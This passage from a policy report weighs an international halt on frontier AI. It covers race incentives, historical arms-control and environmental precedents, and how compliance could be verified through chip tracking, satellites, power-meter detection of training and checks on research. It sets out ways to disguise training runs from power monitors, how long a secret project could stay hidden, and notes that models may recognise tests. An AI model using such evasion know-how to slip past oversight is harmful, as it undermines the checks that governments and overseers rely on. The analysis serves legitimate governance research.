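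Short pauses are consistent with the two-country example, in which a country either wins or loses the whole race. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company loses little ground by pausing for eleven days. He called six weeks "very substantial", and a pause that long would use up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's waiting periods are better evidence of competitive pressure. The company has decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, but it wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. A company that feared falling behind its competitors would adopt a short wait for itself and ask for a longer one that applied to everyone. Critics can reply that a company risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

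Belief in the danger may also be growing inside the companies. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. By early December OpenAI had resumed training, and Anthropic's delay had several weeks left.

### The case for continuing to race

Opponents of a halt think it would reward whoever cheats. Roussel and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They also quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei partly agrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must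 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that the advantage of winning may be smaller than racers think, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A smaller prize would make stopping attractive at a lower L. A well-designed agreement can also limit the gains from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because defectors would find it harder to build a large lead.

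The leader may also lose less by slowing down alone than opponents expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

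The effect of a national rule depends on its design, however. In Gan's model, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most in the late, dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to catch up, and the follower's systems are just as dangerous.

None of this would protect a country that stopped alone for decades. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

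Other critics argue that restrictions would reduce competition between companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and small firms cannot. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as others are trying to catch up. This objection is strongest against rules that every developer must pay to follow. A halt on training the largest models would restrict the leaders first, though it would also protect their existing products from better ones.

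Amodei defends competition because he wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this sometimes works. But he thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that the company encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

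## What past international bans and moratoria achieved

Since 1945, governments have used international agreements to try to restrain atomic bombs, germ weapons, a method of fishing, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, human cloning and, most recently, weapons that choose their own targets. The fishing moratorium and the ozone treaty largely worked, and neither concerned a weapon.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

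In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons while keeping peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for a treaty.

An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic work everywhere, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. An American report published that March had explained why inspectors alone would not be enough. If countries ran their own plants, an inspector would have to judge what each government intended to do with the material, but if only the authority could run them, the existence of any other plant would prove a violation. Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would destroy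 its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted governments to destroy the bombs first and agree on controls later. It abstained when the commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, then blocked progress in the Security Council. By June 1948 the Council had done no more than send the commission's reports to the Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

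*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux, one of the researchers reviewed, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so fairer terms might have failed as well.

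Of the six cases, the Baruch Plan is the most like a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It dealt with a technology that could destroy cities and also had peaceful uses, and it needed the consent of rivals who distrusted each other. Boudreaux concludes that a rival will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. This obstacle is smaller for AI because China is only months behind the United States, so a freeze would require similar sacrifices from both.

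AI is the harder case in another respect. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and governments still disagree about whether it could.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The rule depends on purpose because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory grow the same microbes. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or complain to the Security Council,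 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that defectors, rather than the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme. The first important defector left in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

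Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information. American officials also argued that the inspections would not catch a country determined to cheat.

Wasil and colleagues compare this record with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and inspectors who can visit any of them. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The comparison suggests that a ban on a valuable weapon needs inspectors, but inspectors can miss secret work. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, even though international inspectors were already monitoring the country's declared sites.

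An AI ban would face the same problem as the germ-weapons treaty, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The temptation to cheat would probably be greater, since most members of the germ-weapons treaty gave up little by joining. Germ weapons are unpredictable in battle, and no economy depended on them.

### The moratorium on driftnets, 1991

In the 1980s, boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the Pacific, mostly for squid and tuna, with driftnets up to about 50 kilometres long. The nets hang in the water like curtains and catch whatever swims into them, so they also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In resolution 46/215 of December 1991, the General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it was only a recommendation.

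The large Pacific fleets stopped anyway. The moratorium has no end date and is still in effect, though some boats kept breaking it, including Italian ones that used driftnets in the Mediterranean for years. No UN inspectors enforced the resolution, but coast guards and fishery patrols looked for violators at sea, where a boat handling many kilometres of net is hard to disguise.

The United States supplied most of the pressure. It had threatened trade measures before the vote. A 1992 American law then closed US ports to driftnet boats from countries that kept using the nets, and it allowed the government to ban imports of their fish. Taiwan complied although it is not a UN member, which suggests that access to the American market mattered more than the resolution's legal status. Complying also cost the fleets fairly little, since crews could still catch squid with lines and hooks.

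This is the best precedent for an Assembly resolution against AI, because it shows that a non-binding text can change what people do. But it worked because the United States, which has a huge market, was willing to punish violators. The United States is also home to most of the leading AI developers, and its president has promised to encourage superintelligence.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the requirement to an almost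 complete ban from 1996.

Chemical companies already had substitutes for some uses of CFCs and could see how to develop others, and the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for them. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed outside risked losing its suppliers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs.

Governments report their production and trade every year, and scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

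The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the six bans and moratoria. Every UN member has joined, and they have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes national moratoria on advanced AI, leading to a treaty and a joint international project. It cites the switch from CFCs to safer substitutes called HFCs. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too. A replacement for a banned kind of AI might also need its own rules.

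The ozone treaty is a useful precedent for acting before the worst harm occurs. Governments signed it while scientists were still establishing what had caused the ozone losses over Antarctica, and they began with a partial cut in CFCs. It is a weaker precedent for the cost to companies, because CFCs were a small part of the sales of DuPont, their largest maker, whereas AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

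### The declaration on human cloning, 2005

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, France and Germany asked the UN to draft a treaty against cloning babies. Almost every government opposed this, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. Britain, China and others refused, and the dispute ended the attempt to write a treaty.

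In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. It called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which each side could interpret in its own way. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. No one was responsible for checking compliance.

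Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning, and scientists in Newcastle announced a cloned human embryo two months after the vote. American researchers obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, but national laws, the danger of the procedure and the lack of demand explain this better than the declaration does. Many researchers lost interest in cloning embryos after 2007, when they learned to make similar stem cells from adult skin.

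The dispute over cloning resembles the choice between a ban on superintelligence and a ban on all AI. Governments agreed on a narrow cloning ban but failed to write it into a treaty because some of them insisted on a broad one. Campaigners who demand a ban on all AI could prevent a ban on superintelligence in the same way.

### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The most similar case still under negotiation concerns weapons that use sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

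A group of government experts brought a draft list of "elements for an instrument" to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

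The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will make a recommendation on that question. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

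The agreement is progress, since earlier meetings had only discussed what an instrument might contain. But it took about twelve years to reach, and the rules under discussion are much narrower than a ban on creating AI. The ICRC, for example, wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Governments that cannot yet accept binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept a binding ban on a technology used throughout their economies.

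Supporters of an AI ban can partly answer this by arguing that an autonomous weapon mainly endangers the enemy, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would also endanger its makers, so even a strong military power would gain from a ban. That difference will influence governments only if they believe in the danger.

Reuters reports that some observers want to negotiate outside the consensus system, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban on mines still saves lives in the countries that accept it, but an AI ban without the United States and China would not cover most frontier development.

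### What the successes have in common

The driftnet moratorium and the Montreal Protocol had the advantage that few producers had to change, outsiders could see violations, substitutes were available, and countries gained something by complying.

| Case | Few producers | Visible activity | Substitutes | Rewards for joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | None for the bomb | Few for the Soviet Union | Never agreed |
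| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Other weapons | Few | Secretly broken |
| Driftnets | Yes | Yes | Lines and hooks | Access to American ports and markets | Largely obeyed |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Other chemicals | Trade, extra time and money | Almost entirely ended |
| Human cloning | Yes | No | Other stem cells, later | None | Little effect |
| Autonomous weapons | No, a growing number | No | Weapons that people control | None yet | Talks until 2028 |

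A ban's success depends on whether anyone can put pressure on the producers, as well as on how few there are. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Japan and Taiwan needed the American market, but no country has similar power over the United States or China.

**Few producers.** Frontier AI meets this condition, because a small number of companies train the largest models and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips. AI in general has many more producers, so a ban on all AI would have to cover every university, hospital and hobbyist that trains a small model.

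**Visible activity.** Inspectors can see a large data centre, but from outside they can't tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one. CFC-11 can be detected in the air, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace. Slow detection would be an even bigger problem. Scientists took about six years to report the illegal CFC-11 emissions, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate because it heals over decades. Such a delay would probably be too long for an AI pause because, as Gan argues, the pause holds only while each country can still respond in time to the other's secret progress.

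**Substitutes.** A ban on frontier training would leave specialised AI and existing general models as substitutes for many uses, while a ban on creating any AI would also forbid new substitutes. Neither ban would give a company or an army anything to replace the advantage of being ahead of its rivals.

A treaty could reward countries for joining with chips, access to strong models and help in using them. Wasil and colleagues observe that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates already help members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which countries would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that refused. Such rewards could attract Kenya or Brazil, but the United States and China already have strong models. Each would benefit mainly from the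 other's restraint, and would value that restraint only if it could verify it.

A ban on frontier training therefore meets one condition fairly well and the others partly. A ban on all AI meets none, so its prospects are much worse than those of the driftnet moratorium or the Montreal Protocol were.

### Whether these comparisons mislead

Many researchers doubt that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for history to help. Hatz collects their reasons:

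- nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy;
- software is harder to detect than uranium, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can copy it again;
- companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work;
- experts disagree about the danger of AI;
- AI changes faster than treaties do.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can warn governments about mistakes such as locking in one country's lead, and show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. This is a good reason to study the Baruch Plan, but it does little to show that a ban would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which cites older treaties for each of its articles, acknowledges that these treaties show only that governments can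 adopt such measures, not that the measures would succeed against AI.

The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. Both have binding treaties and inspectors, so they tend to suggest the same approach for AI. Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements that governments had concluded, which leaves out failed attempts such as the Baruch Plan. Hatz included only works that make recommendations about AI, so a study that found nothing useful in nuclear history would probably not have qualified.

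A supporter of a ban could cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of the germ-weapons treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. The treaty surely deserves some of the credit, but American and Soviet security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build bombs. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons, so it is a better model for stopping the spread of advanced AI than for stopping the countries that lead in it. Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. He sees no similar shared interest yet when it comes to AI.

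An opponent of an AI ban could instead cite the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Norway formally objected to it and still hunts whales commercially. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

Even a full list of cases would have two defects. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, notes that history cannot show what would have happened without a ban. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so some of the later decline might have happened without the treaty. A ban can also look like a success while people break it in secret, as the germ-weapons treaty might well have in 1985.

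## Whether compliance could be checked, and at what cost to freedom

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful AI, each would want proof that the other had stopped. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that verification should be very likely to detect cheating, and should do so before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage.

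Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what the chips are computing, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Few factories can make AI chips, and running many of the chips takes a great deal of electricity. Research may leave behind only notes and code, so inspectors would have to watch people to check it.

### Where the chips are

Governments could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to work today, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They did not assess legal or commercial obstacles. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's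 survival.

Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Estimates of China's computing power vary so widely that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for American officials to gain insight into cloud companies' operations.

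Satellites can find the largest data centres. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. In one test, a program that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

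The table shows how visible a hidden site would be and how long it would need to train a model. It assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the rate on which the draft treaty bases its sixteen-chip limit.

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |
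| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless someone hides it deliberately | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

Stricter limits on training are harder to check. A site the size of a shipping container could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in four months, so satellites can't enforce it. Satellites would be more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶, because a site that reached it within four months would usually be large enough to see. But about 3,200 H100-equivalents, drawing some 3 megawatts, could reach that limit in a year, and satellites might miss a site of that size.

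Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on spotting rogue data centres. Even with tracking, a developer might spread training over many small sites, and better methods will reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that other countries could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, as they do with nuclear inspections. Those countries would still have to decide how to respond.

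### What the chips are computing

At a registered site, inspectors would mainly need to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer users). The draft treaty would at first give them continuous physical access to the chips. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already work this way, but no treaty yet provides for inspections inside AI data centres. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

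Power meters could help check compliance by detecting large-scale training. During such training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference does not produce such a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the rhythm even when it drifts. When operators did not try to hide their training runs, the program detected at least 96 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

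Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 percent. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, those gains would offset the extra compute in about seven to fourteen months.

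The power data were all simulated, and the meter responds to any machine with a similar rhythm, not only to AI training. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so inspectors watching a thousand sites would investigate about one innocent operator a day. That seems manageable if an alarm leads to a visit, but not if it leads to sanctions.

Chips could also record their own work. Many already have security features that check their software, and developers could extend these to keep the record. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a chip's own readings identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. Inspectors would also have to trust hardware that the operator controls. Baker and colleagues propose using devices that both sides have vetted to intercept the data passing between chips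 and compare them with what the operator had declared.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Where new chips go | Partly working; full tracking is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Works above about 10 megawatts |
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are off, or doing declared work | Established for other technologies, untried for AI |
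| Power meters | Whether a site is training a model | Tested in simulation |
| Records kept by the chip | What the chip has computed | Basic features exist; tamper-resistant versions don't yet |
| Devices between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Proposed |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Ready to set up; effect on AI projects unknown |

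Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, expect that operators could get around both the on-chip methods and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of the AI Futures Project's plan by one of its contributors, allows one to two years for the monitoring technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that a new consortium coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center", which suggests that nobody has one yet.

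A contributor to War on the Rocks, a magazine about military strategy, argues that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Privacy-preserving technology might ease this problem, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very hard to build checks that would withstand highly capable AI used by the other side.

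### Whether anyone is doing forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research like those in the draft treaty. Some are for finding secret projects. Others are for monitoring declared organisations such as OpenAI, checking how registered chips are used, or stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading. The table gives the main ones, with limitations that Scher or Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

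| Method | What it could detect or prevent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | The existence of a secret project | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Intelligence gathering | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals or messages | Research needs few chips and has little physical presence |
| Interviews and lie detectors | Forbidden work since the ban began | Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening |
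| Search warrants and surprise inspections | Notes, code and records of experiments | No state has yet used the chemical weapons treaty's surprise inspections |
| Auditors and monitoring software in companies | Forbidden work by declared staff | Outside oversight of researchers' devices would be new |
| AI review of code | New training methods | The reviewing AI may be fooled, or may not see all the code |
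| Review of training on registered chips | Use of a secret project's discoveries at large scale | Can't see unregistered chips |
| Scanning what people ask AI models | Use of AI to do forbidden research | People can disguise their requests |
| Testing finished models | Unexplained gains in ability | Models may recognise tests, and a secret model is unavailable |
| Keeping research-capable models and methods secret | Prevents others from using them | Company security is unlikely to stop a determined state |

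Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. For declared companies, he prefers automated reviews that pass a case to a person only when something looks wrong.

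The biggest weakness is that some important research takes very little computing power. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to make about half of the innovations behind two leading models. The draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

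Such a discovery is less useful to someone who can't test it at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the big clusters needed to find out would be under inspection. A ban would also discourage most people who obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. At a threefold annual rate of improvement, a hundredfold saving in compute would take 4.2 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same saving would take 42 years at a tenth of the effort. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

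AI could reverse this gain. A secret project now needs skilled people, and Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Once AI systems can do the research, a project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. This is a good argument for starting any agreement before then. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, which seems right because many of the listed methods have never been tried on AI.

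### How long a secret project could stay hidden

Published estimates mostly concern how large a secret project could be or how long it would take to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Epoch's count, 1.5 percent is about 300,000 chips.

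That decade may not apply to a ban. Under Plan A, a secret project has to overtake legal AI that keeps improving, whereas under a halt it would only have to overtake models that had stopped improving. The estimates also come from people who want an agreement, and the AI Futures Project assumes that the checks are carried out competently.

The more people who know about a secret project, the sooner it is likely to be exposed. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in any year. With 500 people, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent a year, and the project has an even chance of staying secret for about 17 months. With 50 people, it has an even chance of staying secret for nearly 14 years.

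The true rate of whistleblowing can be far below one in a thousand staff a year, as it was in the Soviet germ-weapons programme. At one in a thousand, dozens of its staff would have come forward every year, but the first important defector did not leave until fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Many of the staff may not have known the programme's full purpose, and leaving the Soviet Union was difficult and dangerous. Whistleblowers would probably be a stronger check on a company in California than on a military laboratory in a closed state, and a weak check on any project that used AI instead of staff.

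These figures fall well short of the standard of early and reliable warning. A large secret programme would run a serious risk of discovery, but a small one could plausibly go undetected for years. The harm it could do in that time would depend on how far better methods had reduced the need for chips.

### Surveillance and the power of the enforcers

Civil-liberties objections apply most strongly to the checks on research. Governments would question scientists who were not suspected of any crime, install monitoring software on their computers and review their papers before publication. Scanning what people ask AI models would affect far more people, because it would include ordinary users' questions to chatbots about their health, work or politics. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, but they would also have to prove to outside inspectors that they were scanning everything.

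Even a good screening test would flag mostly innocent people, because few researchers would be breaking the rules. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers are doing forbidden work, and a test flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 27 guilty people and about 300 innocent ones. Interviewers might clear most of the 300, but some could lose a job or a visa first. Polygraphs may well be less accurate than this hypothetical test.

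The enforcers could also abuse their power. Scher warns that bad actors could use his methods for political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. A government that can see which chips are in use and switch them off could cut off the AI that a critical newspaper or an opposition party relied on. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would hold most of this power over everyone else.

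Supporters of a ban reply that unchecked development would concentrate power even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk" but judges this danger smaller than that of the present course, in which AI could give a few people the means of mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. Astral Codex Ten says an uncontrolled race would probably end in oligarchy or extinction.

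This reply has some merit, because a company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence would have more power than any inspectorate, and citizens might have no way to take that power back. But Scher and his co-authors offer no estimate for comparing the two dangers, and the reply assumes that very powerful AI would otherwise arrive soon. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people would give up some freedom to avoid a danger that was not imminent. A halt would also leave governments with today's AI, which can already read messages in bulk.

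Safeguards could reduce the loss of freedom. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to operations that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that automated reviews could be designed to reveal only evidence of a violation. These protections would work best in countries with independent courts and a free press, where citizens also have the most privacy to lose. Where the police already read private messages, the treaty's checks would change less, but a government could use them as an excuse to expand surveillance.

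The reply is convincing for checks on the largest data centres, which cover a few companies' machines and barely affect private life. It is weaker for checks on researchers, because these checks affect people directly and might still miss a small project. Governments could justify them only with strong evidence that a halt without research limits would fail.

### Why a ban on all AI would be harder to police

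Inspectors would lose almost all their advantages if a ban covered all AI. A laptop can train a simple spam filter in minutes, without special chips. The image-recognition program AlexNet, which helped start the current AI boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could repeat that in under two hours, with no unusual cooling or electricity use for anyone to notice.

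| | Ban on the largest training runs | Ban on frontier training and research | Ban on creating any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must watch | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and some smaller ones | Those sites, much smaller clusters and tens of thousands of researchers | Ordinary computers everywhere and tens of millions of programmers |
| Physical traces | Heat, power and chip sales | Few for small experiments | Almost none |
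| Effect on private life | Small | Large for researchers, some for chatbot users | Large for anyone who owns a computer |

The range for data centres comes from a 2023 estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, that probably undercounts sites in China. Their own analysis covers only specialised AI chips. A total ban would also have to cover consumer hardware, because ordinary processors can train small models. Tracking would therefore have to extend from chips made in a few factories to nearly every computer sold.

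Inspectors would also struggle to decide what counts as AI. Fitting a curve to sales figures and training a small model use much of the same mathematics, and a student could do either in a spreadsheet. To catch private violations, governments would need software on people's own machines that could read any program they wrote. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 30 million programmers would produce 300,000 false accusations.

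A government could keep new AI out of shops, hospitals and public services, since companies that sell openly are easy to find. But the ban would mainly stop useful products, while hobbyists, criminals and armies could go on training models in private. Checking small models would also take inspectors away from the large data centres, where developers can train a frontier model fastest. Supporters of a total ban also can't use the reply about concentrated power, because banning spam filters would not prevent a dictatorship.

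## What governments and the UN have done

The best evidence of how far governments would go toward agreeing to a ban is what they have voted for and signed since 2021, though signing a non-binding text takes little commitment.

### Resolutions and new bodies, 2021 to July 2026

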